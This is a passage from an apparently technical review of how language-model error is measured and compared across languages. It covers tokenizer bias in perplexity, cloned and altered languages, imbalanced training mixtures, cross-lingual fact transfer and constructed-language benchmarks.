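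*Apples to Apples?* (Yang, Wilcox and Arnett, 2026) reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English, has a perplexity of 49.8 on English sentences and 9.5 on their Russian translations, which makes it look better at Russian. Its sentence-level negative log-likelihood is 99 for English and 249 for Russian. These figures imply about 25 tokens per English sentence and 110 per Russian one. The tokenizer breaks Russian into tiny fragments, many of them easy to predict from the one before, which lowers the average loss per token. On a grammar test where guessing would score 50%, GPT-2 scored 97% in English and 43% in Russian.

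### How far length drives each metric

To see how general the problem is, Yang and colleagues scored 50 small models, one for each combination of ten languages and five vocabulary sizes. Each model had learned from a single language's version of the same translated texts. They also included *mean reciprocal rank*, which looks at where the correct token came in the model's list of guesses. First place scores 1, second place 1/2, third place 1/3 and so on, and the metric is the average, so higher is better. They then calculated rank correlations between each metric and the length of the test text:

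| Metric | Length counted in | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per character | characters | −0.81 |
| Bits per byte | bytes | −0.94 |
| Perplexity | tokens | −0.93 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | tokens | 0.89 |
| Sentence-level NLL | characters | −0.38 |
| Sentence-level NLL | bytes | 0.14 |
| Sentence-level NLL | tokens | −0.19 |

In the first four rows, longer text goes with a better score. Chinese, which is compact, came last on bits per character and bits per byte. On perplexity, models with small vocabularies did best regardless of language, because a small vocabulary cuts text into more tokens. None of the correlations for sentence-level NLL was statistically significant. But with only ten languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate correlation with the number of characters.

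The same distortions appear in large multilingual models. BLOOM's training data was 31.3% English and 18.3% Chinese, while Yang and colleagues list Russian at 0%. Yet of the four languages they tested, Russian ranked best on perplexity, and Chinese ranked worst on bits per character and bits per byte. Only sentence-level NLL ordered the languages by their share of the training data.

This test assumes that more data leads to better predictions, which is partly what research on scarcity is meant to test. The assumption is safe when one language has nearly a third of the data and another has almost none. Choosing a metric this way would be circular for languages with similar amounts of data, where structure might matter more.

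Shani and colleagues recommend reporting scores per character or per *morpheme*, the smallest meaningful part of a word. Yang and colleagues reject per-character scores because of the results above. They also argue against any metric that divides by the length of the language's own text. One metric that does not is *bits per English character*, which divides the total by the length of the English version. That length is the same for every language, so the metric ranks languages exactly as sentence-level NLL does.

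### Whether any metric is fair across languages

Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, doubt that any of these metrics is comparable across all languages. A model learns to predict wording, and the same meaning can be worded in many ways. They took about 2,000 English news sentences, each with four German versions: two translations and a free paraphrase of each. They scored the English and German sentences with per-token NLL (the logarithm of perplexity), bits per character and mean reciprocal rank. For 47% to 52% of the English sentences, some German versions scored better than the English and others worse.

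With models trained on one language each, all four German sets had a lower average per-token NLL than the English, at 6.43 to 6.64 against 6.91. Poelman and de Lhoneux then regrouped the German sentences, putting the easiest version of each into one set and the hardest into another, and the averages became 5.89 and 7.23. Whether German appears easier or harder to model than English therefore depends on which version of each sentence is used.

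This is a worst case, since nobody builds a test set by picking the wording that is easiest for a model. But it proves that texts with the same meaning can get different scores, and a translator with a consistently plain style could shift the scores of a whole test set in one direction.

In response, Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with sentence-level NLL and without the paraphrases. English had a lower total NLL than either German translation, and than sets made from the easier or harder translation of each sentence. The perplexity ranking depended on which translation they used. Rankings were unstable in random samples of up to 100 sentences but stabilized at around 500. Bits per character and bits per byte also gave stable rankings, but they ranked the languages differently, so stability alone does not show that a metric is correct.

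Yang and colleagues left out the paraphrases because they think paraphrases often differ in meaning. "Do you know how to play chess?" is about knowledge, while "Can you play chess?" might also be about whether someone has a board or is allowed to play. They admit that including paraphrases could have changed the result, and that translations can also differ in information, though they expect those differences to be smaller. A sample of 500 sentences averages out accidental differences but not systematic ones. The experiment also covers only one pair of related languages, and English was always the original, so the lower English total might partly reflect a difference between original and translated text.

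Comparing languages by sentence-level NLL assumes that translations carry equal information. Grammar alone can make this assumption false. "My friend arrived" does not reveal whether the friend is a man or a woman, but a Russian translation normally has to, so a model has one more thing to predict in Russian. Yang and colleagues accept that the metric mixes how well a model has learned a language with how much information the language puts into a sentence. They still consider it the least biased option, because the remaining bias comes from the language rather than an engineer's choice. That is reasonable, but it means that a higher total NLL does not prove that a model is worse.

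The choice of metric matters more for the structural effect than for the scarcity effect. Measuring the scarcity effect means comparing a language with itself at two amounts of data. If the test text and tokenizer stay the same, perplexity, bits per character, bits per byte and sentence-level NLL all rank the two results in the same order. The structural effect is a difference between two languages, and which one looks harder can depend on the metric. Calculating the share of a gap due to scarcity requires measuring both effects, so it requires a metric that works across languages.

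### Why benchmark scores are hard to match

Researchers could avoid these metrics by giving models the same exam in every language, but it is hard to keep the difficulty equal across languages. Yang and colleagues consider translated tests reasonable for mathematics and reasoning if the translation is good. But even a faithful translation can be unsuitable if the questions are about another country's law or customs.

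Localised exams, such as the Korean, Indonesian and Turkish versions of a well-known general-knowledge exam, solve that problem by using questions written for each country. Scores on localised tests agree better with people's preferences than scores on translated ones. But nobody has matched the questions for difficulty, so a model that gets 70% on both the Korean and the Indonesian exam may still be much better in one language than in the other. The exams also test both language and local knowledge, and a low score could reflect a lack of either.

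Grammar tests have a narrower focus, but they are no easier to match across languages. MultiBLiMP, which tests agreement between words such as subject and verb, has 4,615 items for Old Russian and seven for Gujarati, where a single mistake lowers the score by 14 percentage points. The task also varies. Swahili has about ten noun classes, which makes agreement complicated, while Chinese verbs do not change with their subject, so there is no comparable agreement to test.

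## Cloned languages with equal difficulty and unequal data

Translated tests never match exactly, so researchers can copy a language instead of translating it. A *cloned language* has the same grammar, meaning and statistics as the original but uses separate tokens. If a model predicts the original better than the clone, the difference cannot come from the language itself.

### How to clone a language

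Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, built a tokenizer with 2,048 tokens from an English New Testament. They then made a second English by adding 2,048 to every token's number, so token 195 became token 2,243. The combined vocabulary had 4,096 tokens.

A language model receives words as token numbers, not letters. For each token it learns an *embedding*, a list of numbers that serves as the token's first internal representation. Embeddings start out random, so nothing in them initially indicates that tokens 195 and 2,243 mean the same thing. The model can learn this only from the contexts in which the tokens appear, as with an English word and its Yoruba translation.

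Researchers control the amount of data by randomly assigning each training text to the original language or its clone. If each text has a 90% chance of going to the original and a 10% chance of going to the clone, the clone is rare, but its texts have the same topics and writing quality on average.

The idea goes back to K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*. They shifted the characters of English text, rather than its token numbers, and called the result Fake-English. They wanted to test whether a model can apply what it learned in one language to another when the two share no tokens. They took a bilingual version of BERT, an older model that learns by filling in missing words, and trained it in Fake-English to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 78.0% of the time in Fake-English and 77.5% in real English, so this skill transferred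 without shared tokens.

If separate models learned the original and the clone from the same amount of text, they would do equally well, apart from chance. The structural effect in the earlier equation is therefore zero, and scarcity explains the entire gap regardless of the order in which a researcher makes the comparisons. Perplexity is also a fair measure, because a sentence has the same number of tokens in both copies. But when a single model learns both, its error on one copy also depends on how much text it is trained on in the other, and on the order of training. Clones let researchers study these training effects without any difference in difficulty.

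### A dominant clone and a rare one

Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, used clones to test the effect of unequal data. Their standard model had 85 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and trained on 1.2 billion tokens of English books. They measured how much a model gains from learning two languages together by its *token efficiency* in each:

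$$\text{token efficiency} = \frac{\text{tokens a single-language model would need for the same perplexity}}{\text{tokens of that language the joint model saw}}$$

They estimated the numerator from a learning curve for single-language models. A value above 1 means joint training helped, and a value below 1 means it hurt.

| Training text | Perplexity, first clone | Perplexity, second clone | Token efficiency |
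|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion tokens of one clone | 21.9 | – | 1 |
| 600 million tokens of one clone | 25.3 | – | 1 |
| 120 million tokens of one clone | 48.4 | – | 1 |
| 1.2 billion tokens, split 50/50 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 0.89 for both |
| 1.2 billion tokens, split 90/10 | 22.5 | 32.8 | 1.00 and 2.08 |

A model that treated the two clones as one language would have reached 21.9 on both, whatever the split. With an even split, the actual model reached only 26.1, slightly worse than a model trained only on 600 million tokens of one clone, even though the other 600 million tokens contained the same grammar and vocabulary.

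Surprisingly, joint training with a 90/10 split gave the rare clone a perplexity of 32.8, far better than the 48.4 it would have had alone. Its 120 million tokens were as effective as about 250 million would have been in separate training, and the dominant clone did no worse. Joint training reduced the perplexity gap between the clones to about 10 points, from the 26 or so that separate training would have left, without any extra text in the rare clone.

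The rare clone still did worse than with an even split, where it would have had five times as much text. At this scale, a dominant language made each token of the rare one more useful, but not by enough to make up for having fewer tokens.

### Signs of shared representations

Schäfer and colleagues compared embeddings to see whether the models were reusing what they had learned from the dominant clone for the rare one. They measured *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Matching tokens had an average similarity of 0.02 in the model with an even split and 0.28 in an imbalanced one. (The main text gives the imbalanced split as 90/10, but an appendix gives it as 95/5.) Frequent tokens matched more closely than rare ones.

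They also compared *gradients*, the adjustments that a piece of text would make to the model's parameters. The average similarity between the gradients for the same sentence in both clones was 0.07 with an even split and 0.53 with a 90/10 split. So in the imbalanced model, a sentence in the dominant clone changed the parameters in roughly the way its copy in the rare clone would have. This is the most direct evidence that text in one clone substituted for text in the other during training.

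The researchers also trained the models further on language-understanding tasks in the first clone only. The models with more imbalanced pretraining then did better on the same tasks in the second clone.

Only the split changed, so imbalance must have caused both the greater similarity and the higher token efficiency. The experiment does not prove that the similarity produced the efficiency, although that is the natural reading. It also does not explain why imbalance leads to sharing. Perhaps the model learns the dominant clone first, and reusing that knowledge is then easier than learning the rare clone from scratch.

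Dufter and Schütze had proposed a different cause of sharing, limited capacity. A small model doesn't have room to store two languages separately, so it learns what they have in common. They scored their models from 0 to 1 on how well matching words and sentences lined up across the clones. Removing three features that tied the languages together, such as shared position markers, lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.12. Also making the model much larger lowered it to 0.00. But limited capacity cannot fully explain the benefit of imbalance, because Schäfer and colleagues found that the benefit also grew when they made their standard model larger.

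### More clones, longer training and changing schedules

With ten clones instead of two, even an equal split helped, giving each clone a token efficiency of about 1.7 on 120 million tokens. Schäfer and colleagues then gave one clone half of the text and divided the rest among the other nine. Each rare clone had only about 67 million tokens, yet its perplexity fell from about 35.7 to 33.4. The dominant clone's perplexity fell to 24.6, so every clone did better than with equal shares.

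Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained models on two to eight clones, always with equal shares of the data. One model needed 5.0 times as many training steps to reach a given error with eight clones as with one language. Without any sharing between clones, it would have needed about eight times as many, so the token efficiency was roughly 8/5 = 1.6, close to the figure for ten clones. But after about 131 billion tokens, models of every size from 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters had higher final error the more clones they learned. Howe and Wingate attribute this to the clones competing for capacity.

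The loss of accuracy disappeared when matching tokens started with identical embeddings that training could then change freely. So the model can represent all the clones together without this loss, but ordinary training from random embeddings does not lead it to do so. Adding translated text to the training data did not help a model with two clones either, even though the model quickly learned to translate between them almost perfectly.

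Longer training widened the difference between even and uneven splits. Schäfer and colleagues found that the token efficiency of an even split fell from 0.89 to 0.73 when they doubled the data and to 0.64 when they tripled it. In a 90/10 split, the rare clone's token efficiency rose above 3 with twice the data. After 4.8 billion tokens, the 90/10 split gave lower perplexity than the even split in both clones, although the rare clone had only a fifth as much text as in the even split. The same was true for a model with about 300 million parameters.

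They then tested whether a model could benefit from imbalance while seeing equal amounts of each clone overall. For the first half of training, 90% of the text was in the first clone, and for the second half, 90% was in the second. With 3.6 billion tokens, perplexity was 21.5 in the first clone and 19.3 in the second, compared with 22.2 in both under a constant even split. With 1.2 billion tokens, only the second clone improved.

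Switching completely from one clone to the other halfway through training hurt performance on both. After the switch, perplexity on the first clone rose above a billion, while perplexity on the second fell only to 31.4. A model trained on the same amount of one clone alone had reached 25.3.

The schedules also produced a perplexity gap, 21.5 versus 19.3, between two clones with the same structure and the same total amount of text. Neither scarcity nor intrinsic difficulty can explain this gap. It is a design artefact caused by the order in which the model saw its data.

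### The same test with English and French

Schäfer and colleagues repeated the experiment with English and French, both with separate vocabularies and with a merged one, in which words or parts of words found in both languages share a token. These are the results for French when it made up 10% of the text, next to those for the rare clone:

| Rare language (120 million tokens) | Perplexity alone | Perplexity with a dominant language | Token efficiency |
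|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned English | 48.4 | 32.8 | 2.08 |
| French, separate vocabularies | 34.1 | 31.9 | 1.05 |
| French, merged vocabulary | 34.1 | 29.0 | 1.27 |

French gained from English, but much less than the clone did. Even splits again hurt both languages, with token efficiencies between 0.82 and 0.91.

Unlike with clones, neither the internal representations nor the gradients were clearly more alike across English and French in the imbalanced models. With longer training, the rare language's token efficiency fell below 1, the opposite of what happened with clones. A larger model nearly doubled that efficiency, however. None of the schedules beat an even mixture in both languages. Schäfer and colleagues therefore consider it unproven that imbalance causes sharing between real languages.

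Transfer from the more common language could be a simpler explanation for the French results. In a 90/10 split, there are nine tokens of that language for every token of the rare one, so even weak transfer makes a noticeable difference. But this cannot explain why a rare clone sometimes did better with less text of its own.

Larger studies of real languages show that a dominant language can clearly help, but they do not show that dominance itself makes a model share more. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that grammatical concepts carry over between languages equally well whether the pretraining text is balanced or imbalanced. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared English and Russian as the dominant language for Slavic languages and for languages in Cyrillic script. The two worked about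 equally well when the dominant language made up no more than half of the training mixture. Above half, when the smaller languages had very little text of their own, Russian helped more.

### Why clones give an upper bound

Two clones are more alike than any two real languages, so transfer between clones is a rough upper bound on transfer between real languages with the same model and training. If a model cannot apply what it learns from a language to an exact copy of it, there is little reason to expect it to do so for a different language. But success with clones does not guarantee success with real languages, as the French results showed.

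The bound applies only to languages with no tokens in common, but many real languages share names, numbers and loanwords. With a merged vocabulary and an even split, English had a token efficiency of 0.91 alongside French, slightly above the 0.89 for clones. When Schäfer and colleagues let their clones share a small fraction of tokens, performance improved significantly.

Later experiments support this exception. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs of real languages and controlled how many tokens each pair shared. Models with shared tokens did better on two comprehension benchmarks than models without any, and scores generally rose with more sharing. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) tested whether a model would apply a grammatical rule learned in one language to a second language whose training text gave no direct evidence for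 the rule. Completely separate vocabularies nearly eliminated this transfer, but 1,000 shared tokens were enough to restore it. This may help explain why Longpre and colleagues saw more transfer between languages with the same script.

### Facts transfer less easily than fluency

A model can have low perplexity in a rare clone and still be unable to use the dominant clone's facts there. In *PreAlign*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 10 billion tokens of English and 100 million of a clone. Perplexity in the clone was 47.2 when the model trained on the clone text alone, 21.6 when English was added, and 16.2 when the model had 10 billion tokens of the clone. Adding English thus closed about four-fifths of the perplexity gap caused by the missing clone text. But when the researchers added invented facts to the English text and tested the model on them in the clone, it picked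 the right statement out of four only 26.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. Teaching the model before pretraining to represent matching words similarly raised this to 90.3%.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) measured the transfer of facts more precisely in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company sells silver-plated bicycles, and inserted each one up to about 1,000 times in either language. They estimated how much seeing a fact in one language improves answers in the other, as a percentage of the improvement from seeing it in the language of the question. Between two clones of English, the score was −2.6% for a model with 360 million parameters and −1.5% for one with 7 billion, both indistinguishable from zero. Even when the clones had identical text apart from the invented facts, the score was −0.1%.

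Separate tokens were the only barrier, so the failure is a design artefact. Making a fifth of each embedding identical across the two clones raised the score only to 8.6%, but making half identical raised it to 82.7%. Gaber and colleagues then tried the remedy on real languages. They replaced each Arabic word with the tokens of its English translation but kept Arabic word order and grammar. The score rose from 0.9% to 12.6% for English and Arabic, and the same method raised it from 1.9% to 23.3% for English and Russian. Most of the value of a fact in the other language was still lost, perhaps because word-by-word dictionaries are crude or because the languages themselves differ.

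All of these models were trained on equal amounts of both languages, so we cannot tell from them whether imbalance would help. Li and colleagues found that facts did not transfer even with a hundred times more English data than clone data, which suggests that imbalance would not help much.

Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, trained tiny models on two artificial languages to study what makes facts transfer between languages. Each language was a set of sentence patterns for stating when and where people were born or died. Models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had learned them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. Transfer worked when a model formed shared representations early in training. It worked less well when the languages were easy to tell apart, or when knowing the language helped the model guess the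 answer, as when Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often. Blum and colleagues confirmed the second cause by adding new facts. Transfer was better when the additions made each city and year equally common in both languages than when they exaggerated existing differences.

Real text has both properties, especially when languages use different scripts. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) continued training an English model on Persian text after removing every mention of the people and things in the test questions. It found very little transfer of facts from English on questions whose wrong answers were hard to rule out.

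Current systems may do better, since the largest model in the experiments with invented facts had only 7 billion parameters. Claude Fable 5.2's strong exam results in Yoruba are some evidence for this, because its training data probably did not include most of the answers in that language.

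## Altered languages with equal data and unequal structure

Altered languages keep the amount of data the same and change the structure, the reverse of cloned languages. Researchers take a collection of text, alter one grammatical property in every sentence, and train identical models from scratch on the original and the altered copy. Both versions cover the same topics in the same number of sentences, so scarcity cannot explain a difference in error, which must come from the change in structure or from mistakes the researchers made while altering the text.

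### Changing one property of a sentence

English relies mostly on word order to show who does what to whom. Other languages use *case marking*, an ending or separate particle that shows a noun's role. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* gives the Czech example "Robot maluje kočku" ("The robot paints the cat"). The three words can appear in any order without changing the core meaning, because the ending of "kočku" marks the cat as the object.

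A researcher could change either property in English. The table marks the subject with "ga" and the object with "o", as do the artificial languages in *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?* (El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe, 2026).

| Change | Sentence |
|---|---|
| None | The robot paints the cat |
| Verb moved to the end | The robot the cat paints |
| Case markers added | The robot ga paints the cat o |
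| Case markers added, object moved to the front | The cat o paints the robot ga |

In the last version the robot is still the painter, although the cat comes first.

Ravfogel and colleagues used this design in 2019. They started from English sentences with reliable grammatical annotations, according to *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025), and produced versions with different agreement systems and with each of the six possible orders of subject, verb and object. White and Cotterell (2021) instead generated sentences from artificial grammars, which give full control but produce much simpler sentences than those in real text. Altering real text preserves its richness, but software has to identify the grammatical structure of millions of sentences, and its mistakes make the altered copy messier than the original.

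### Scrambled and counting-based languages

The best-known experiment of this kind began as a test of a claim by the linguist Noam Chomsky and others. They held that language models learn *impossible languages*, which no human could acquire, just as easily as real ones. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, made several such languages from a standard English collection of about 100 million words. For each one they trained five models from scratch, using the design of GPT-2's smallest version. Here are some of their alterations of "He cleans his very messy bookshelf.", in which the tokenizer splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf":

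| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| Random order, different for every sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Fixed reordering within every three tokens | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Every other token first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| Verb ending replaced by a marker, S, four words later | He clean his very messy bookshelf S . |

The last language was compared with a version of English that had the same marker directly after the verb, so the marker itself could not cause a difference between them.

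Unaltered English had lower perplexity than every shuffled language throughout training. Random order had the highest perplexity, followed by languages with one fixed order for each sentence length, then languages shuffled within small windows, which were easier when the window was smaller. Reversed sentences had perplexity much closer to that of English. The counting languages were nearly as easy as the version with the marker in its natural place.

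Random order is hard partly because it has no rule to learn. Ten different words can stand in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, so shuffling them can add as much as $\log_2(10!) \approx 22$ bits of noise, in the sense introduced earlier, that no model could predict in each sentence. The other alterations are reversible, so they add none. A perfect predictor would have the same total surprise on the altered sentence as on the original, so the extra error must come from the way these models learn.

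Kallini and colleagues think the models depend on *information locality*, the tendency of words that help predict each other to appear close together. Reversing a sentence keeps neighbouring words together, while shuffling separates them. When the order depends on sentence length, a model that reads from left to right must also predict words before the length is available.

The counting rule slowed learning but did not prevent it. Models learned to predict the marker four words after the verb, though less confidently than directly after it. They did better when the rule counted tokens instead of words. Kallini and colleagues then swapped internal representations between sentences with singular and plural subjects to see where the models stored the information used to choose the marker. All the models used the same mechanism, but those trained on the natural rule developed it sooner, after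 about 1,500 training steps.

Critics read the results differently. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) points out that models learned several impossible languages easily and that the hardest one was a random shuffle. In *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026) note that the case for a bias towards human languages rests largely on differences in sample efficiency, or how much a model learns from a given amount of data. These differences may be weak evidence about human nature, but they are directly relevant to gaps between groups, because if a language's structure makes learning less efficient, its speakers need more text to get the same quality.

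### The same test in other languages

*Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the English results hold in other languages by repeating the shuffling experiments in 12 languages from four families, using about a million sentences with translations in all 12. In 11 of the languages, the original had lower perplexity than every altered version. In Italian, swapping each pair of neighbouring tokens gave slightly lower perplexity than the original, but the difference was not statistically significant.

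The separation was weaker when Yang and colleagues pooled all the languages. Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexity than English with its tokens shuffled in windows of three. A simple classifier that used only perplexity to tell natural from impossible languages got an F1 score of 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

The results within each language are more trustworthy than the overlap between languages, because perplexities are not comparable across tokenizers. Each language had its own tokenizer, and the one for Chinese, the language that came out easiest, split text into single characters. Comparing a language with its own shuffled version largely avoids this problem. The overlap is therefore not good evidence that the structural differences between natural languages are as large as the effect of scrambling English.

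In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about natural and impossible languages. They trained models of the same design on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of nine languages. The models usually learned the altered version as easily as the original, and sometimes more easily. Scores differed more between languages than between a language and its altered versions. Ziv and colleagues attribute the differences between languages to inherent properties, because they prepared all the text identically. However, Finnish and Italian Wikipedia articles differ in content, and the scores were again perplexities, so the differences in score may not be structural.

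The unit of shuffling may explain some of the disagreement. Kallini and colleagues moved tokens, which can scatter the pieces of a word across the sentence, while Ziv and colleagues split the text at spaces, which keeps words whole. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation* compared the two methods in ten languages and found that shuffling pieces of words raised error more, especially in Baltic, Slavic and Uralic languages. But shuffling whole words also raised error in all ten, so the unit cannot explain all of the disagreement.

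### Word orders that real languages avoid

No community speaks a language that rearranges words according to sentence length. Milder changes are more informative about real gaps, because real languages also differ in milder ways.

Linguists have found that some orders of determiner, number, adjective and noun are common across languages and others never occur. Yang and colleagues imposed a single order on every noun phrase in English, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. In one version, "She enjoyed the three fantastically interesting books a lot" became "She enjoyed books three the fantastically interesting a lot", an order that no known language uses.

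Yang and colleagues tried five orders, including two that no known language uses, and all five had lower perplexity than the original text. The orders that occur in real languages did not differ significantly from those that don't. The likely reason for the drop is that real English has exceptions, such as "a beautiful five days", which a uniform order removes. Even the usual English order had lower perplexity than real English once it had no exceptions. When they randomly shuffled the words inside each noun phrase, perplexity returned to the original level or rose above it, so for these models the consistency of an order mattered more than which order it was.

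Xu and colleagues tested *implausible languages*, which people could probably learn but which break a tendency common among languages. For example, languages that put the verb before the object, like English, usually put "in" before "the house", while languages that put the verb last, like Japanese, usually put the equivalent of "in" after it. In the 2026 version of their study, they broke five such tendencies, one at a time, in 100 million words each of English and Japanese. In one altered English, "he was active in the student wing" should become "he active in the student wing was". Using two languages with opposite word orders helped rule out a general bias in the models toward one order.

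The real language had significantly lower perplexity in six of the ten comparisons, including all five in English, but the differences were small. When the models had to choose between the right and wrong order for their own language, those trained on the real language were more accurate in all ten comparisons, though those trained on altered text still chose correctly far more often than chance. On a broader grammar test, the models trained on the real language did better in six of the ten.

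These results suggest a real but weak structural effect, and two features of the study may exaggerate it. Xu and colleagues counted 12 measurements from each training run as separate data points, although scores from the same run are closely related, which makes statistical significance easier to reach. The software that altered the languages also made mistakes. For most of the changes, about 80% of its swaps were correct, but for the change that moved "was", only 59% were, though many of those errors were minor. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot entirely rule out that such errors affected the results.

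### From slight to complete disorder

*Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation* replaces the separate types of shuffling with a single dial, $\theta$. For each sentence length, the researchers drew one new word order $\pi$ with probability

$$P(\pi) = \frac{e^{-\theta\, d(\pi)}}{Z}$$

where $d(\pi)$ is the number of swaps between neighbouring words needed to restore the original order, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A large positive $\theta$ leaves sentences almost unchanged. At $\theta = 1$, "the robot paints the cat" might become "robot the paints cat the". At zero every order is equally likely, and a large negative $\theta$ reverses the sentence.

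The researchers trained small models on 650,000 sentences of European Parliament speeches in each of ten languages. Error rose as $\theta$ approached zero from either side. Reversal raised error only about 6% as much as fully irregular order did. This is more evidence that models depend on which words are neighbours much more than on the direction in which they read them.

Languages with fairly free word order, such as Czech and Finnish, were as a group no more robust to shuffling than English or French. Simple vocabulary statistics were better predictors of error, such as how much of the text the 100 most frequent words cover, how long words are and how many different words there are. A model based on these statistics explained 97% of the variation in error on languages it had not been fitted to.

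That figure overstates how well vocabulary explains differences between languages, because it includes the rise and fall with $\theta$, which all ten languages share. At a fixed $\theta$, the statistics explained 79% on average. The error was also averaged per token, and some of the predictors measure how each tokenizer split the text. With only ten European languages, the result justifies studying vocabulary further but does not show that vocabulary is a cause.

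### When the training schedule changes which language is easy

The ranking of structures by difficulty can change even when the model design and the data stay the same. El-Naggar and colleagues used 96 artificial languages that differ only in word order. Each combines one of the six orders of subject, verb and object with four yes-or-no choices, such as whether adjectives precede nouns ($6 \times 2^4 = 96$). Every language had 80,000 training sentences of three to eight words.

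Training normally presents sentences in random order. El-Naggar and colleagues compared this with *curriculum learning*, in which simpler examples come first. They started with three-word sentences and increased the length one word at a time, mixing in a few shorter sentences to prevent forgetting.

For the LSTM, an older type of neural network, the difficulty of the 96 languages under one schedule had almost no correlation with their difficulty under the other (0.036 on sentences as short as those in training). But the languages differed little in difficulty. With random ordering, average perplexity across the six basic orders ranged only from 38.4 to 39.1.

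A more convincing case comes from transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sentences longer than any in training. The correlation between schedules was 0.276, and the differences between languages were larger:

| Basic order | Perplexity, random schedule | Perplexity, short sentences first |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb–object | 97.9 | 83.1 |
| Verb–object–subject | 97.9 | 96.2 |
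| Object–subject–verb | 99.4 | 112.9 |
| Subject–object–verb | 102.3 | 95.1 |
| Object–verb–subject | 104.0 | 89.9 |
| Verb–subject–object | 107.6 | 106.2 |

Object–subject–verb went from one of the easier orders to the hardest, while object–verb–subject moved from fifth place to second. A researcher who used only one schedule could mistake such a difference for intrinsic difficulty, but it is at least partly an artefact of the design, like the gap between clones trained on changing schedules.

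### Constructed languages

Klingon and Esperanto are *constructed languages*, which people invented deliberately. Such languages combine unusual structures with small amounts of text, so they might seem well suited to testing how structure affects learning when text is scarce. For *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected translations between English and 21 constructed languages, then trained Qwen3.5-9B, a Chinese open-weight model, separately on each of the eight with enough text.

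Unlike the models in the other experiments, Qwen had already learned many natural languages, which made a large difference. Interlingua takes its vocabulary from Romance languages and English, so someone who reads Spanish can follow much of "Tote le esseres human nasce libere e equal" ("All human beings are born free and equal"). In Kotava, whose vocabulary is invented, the same passage begins "Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf is miltaf".

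The scores below are for translation from English, before training and after training on about a million tokens in the language. They measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Language | Source of vocabulary | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlingua | Existing languages | 58.3 | 70.8 |
| Esperanto | Existing languages | 49.5 | 54.3 |
| Ido | Existing languages | 37.5 | 51.0 |
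| Lingua Franca Nova | Existing languages | 30.3 | 64.2 |
| Toki Pona | Existing languages | 13.3 | 59.6 |
| Lojban | Existing languages | 9.0 | 43.5 |
| Quenya | Invented | 8.6 | 68.3 |
| Klingon | Invented | 7.9 | 56.5 |

Jeong and colleagues report that languages built from existing ones start high and improve smoothly, whereas invented ones stay low for about the first 16,000 tokens and then rise steeply. The invented group contains only Quenya and Klingon. Lojban and Toki Pona also start low, although their words come from existing languages. Lojban's words no longer closely resemble their sources, and Toki Pona has only about 130 words, so "hovercraft" becomes "water-moving house". A resemblance that the model can use seems to help, whatever the history of the words.

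Relatedness therefore works like extra data. Qwen had already learned much of Interlingua from Spanish and Italian text, but it had to learn Klingon's vocabulary from the new text. In a further experiment that supports this explanation, Jeong and colleagues gave the untrained model dictionary entries for the words in a sentence. Its translations into English improved on average by 9.8 points for invented languages and 5.1 for the others.

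Direct exposure contributes too, since the web contains far more Esperanto than Klingon. Jeong and colleagues estimated exposure by searching the public training text of the model OLMo 2. Among languages built from existing ones, those that appeared more often got higher scores, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.56 for the two directions of translation. They found no such link for languages invented from scratch.

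These results can be explained without assuming that Klingon or Quenya is intrinsically harder. Quenya ended with a higher score than Esperanto, but the final scores do not rank the languages because the test sentences differed. Researchers who stopped after 16,000 tokens could easily have mistaken the effect of lacking a well-resourced relative for intrinsic difficulty.

### Whether structure is enough to explain real gaps

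The experiments with altered text show that structure can affect learning when the amount of data is equal. Structure can explain an observed gap between two languages, such as English and Swahili, only if its effect is large enough.

The learning curve from earlier gives a sense of scale. Suppose an altered grammar leaves the floor and the exponent $\alpha$ unchanged but multiplies the reducible error by $k$:

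$$\text{error} = \text{floor} + k\,A\,n^{-\alpha}$$

A model then needs $k^{1/\alpha}$ times as much data to reach the same error. If the structure makes the reducible error 10% larger, the model needs 1.21 times as much data with $\alpha = 0.5$, or 1.6 times with $\alpha = 0.2$. The collection that Longpre and colleagues used had about 3,600 times as many tokens of English as of Swahili. For a structural difference to increase the data needed by that factor, it would have to multiply the reducible error by 60 with $\alpha = 0.5$, or by 5 with $\alpha = 0.2$. No effect in the experiments with plausible word orders comes close to fivefold. The calculation would not apply if the structure also raised the error floor.

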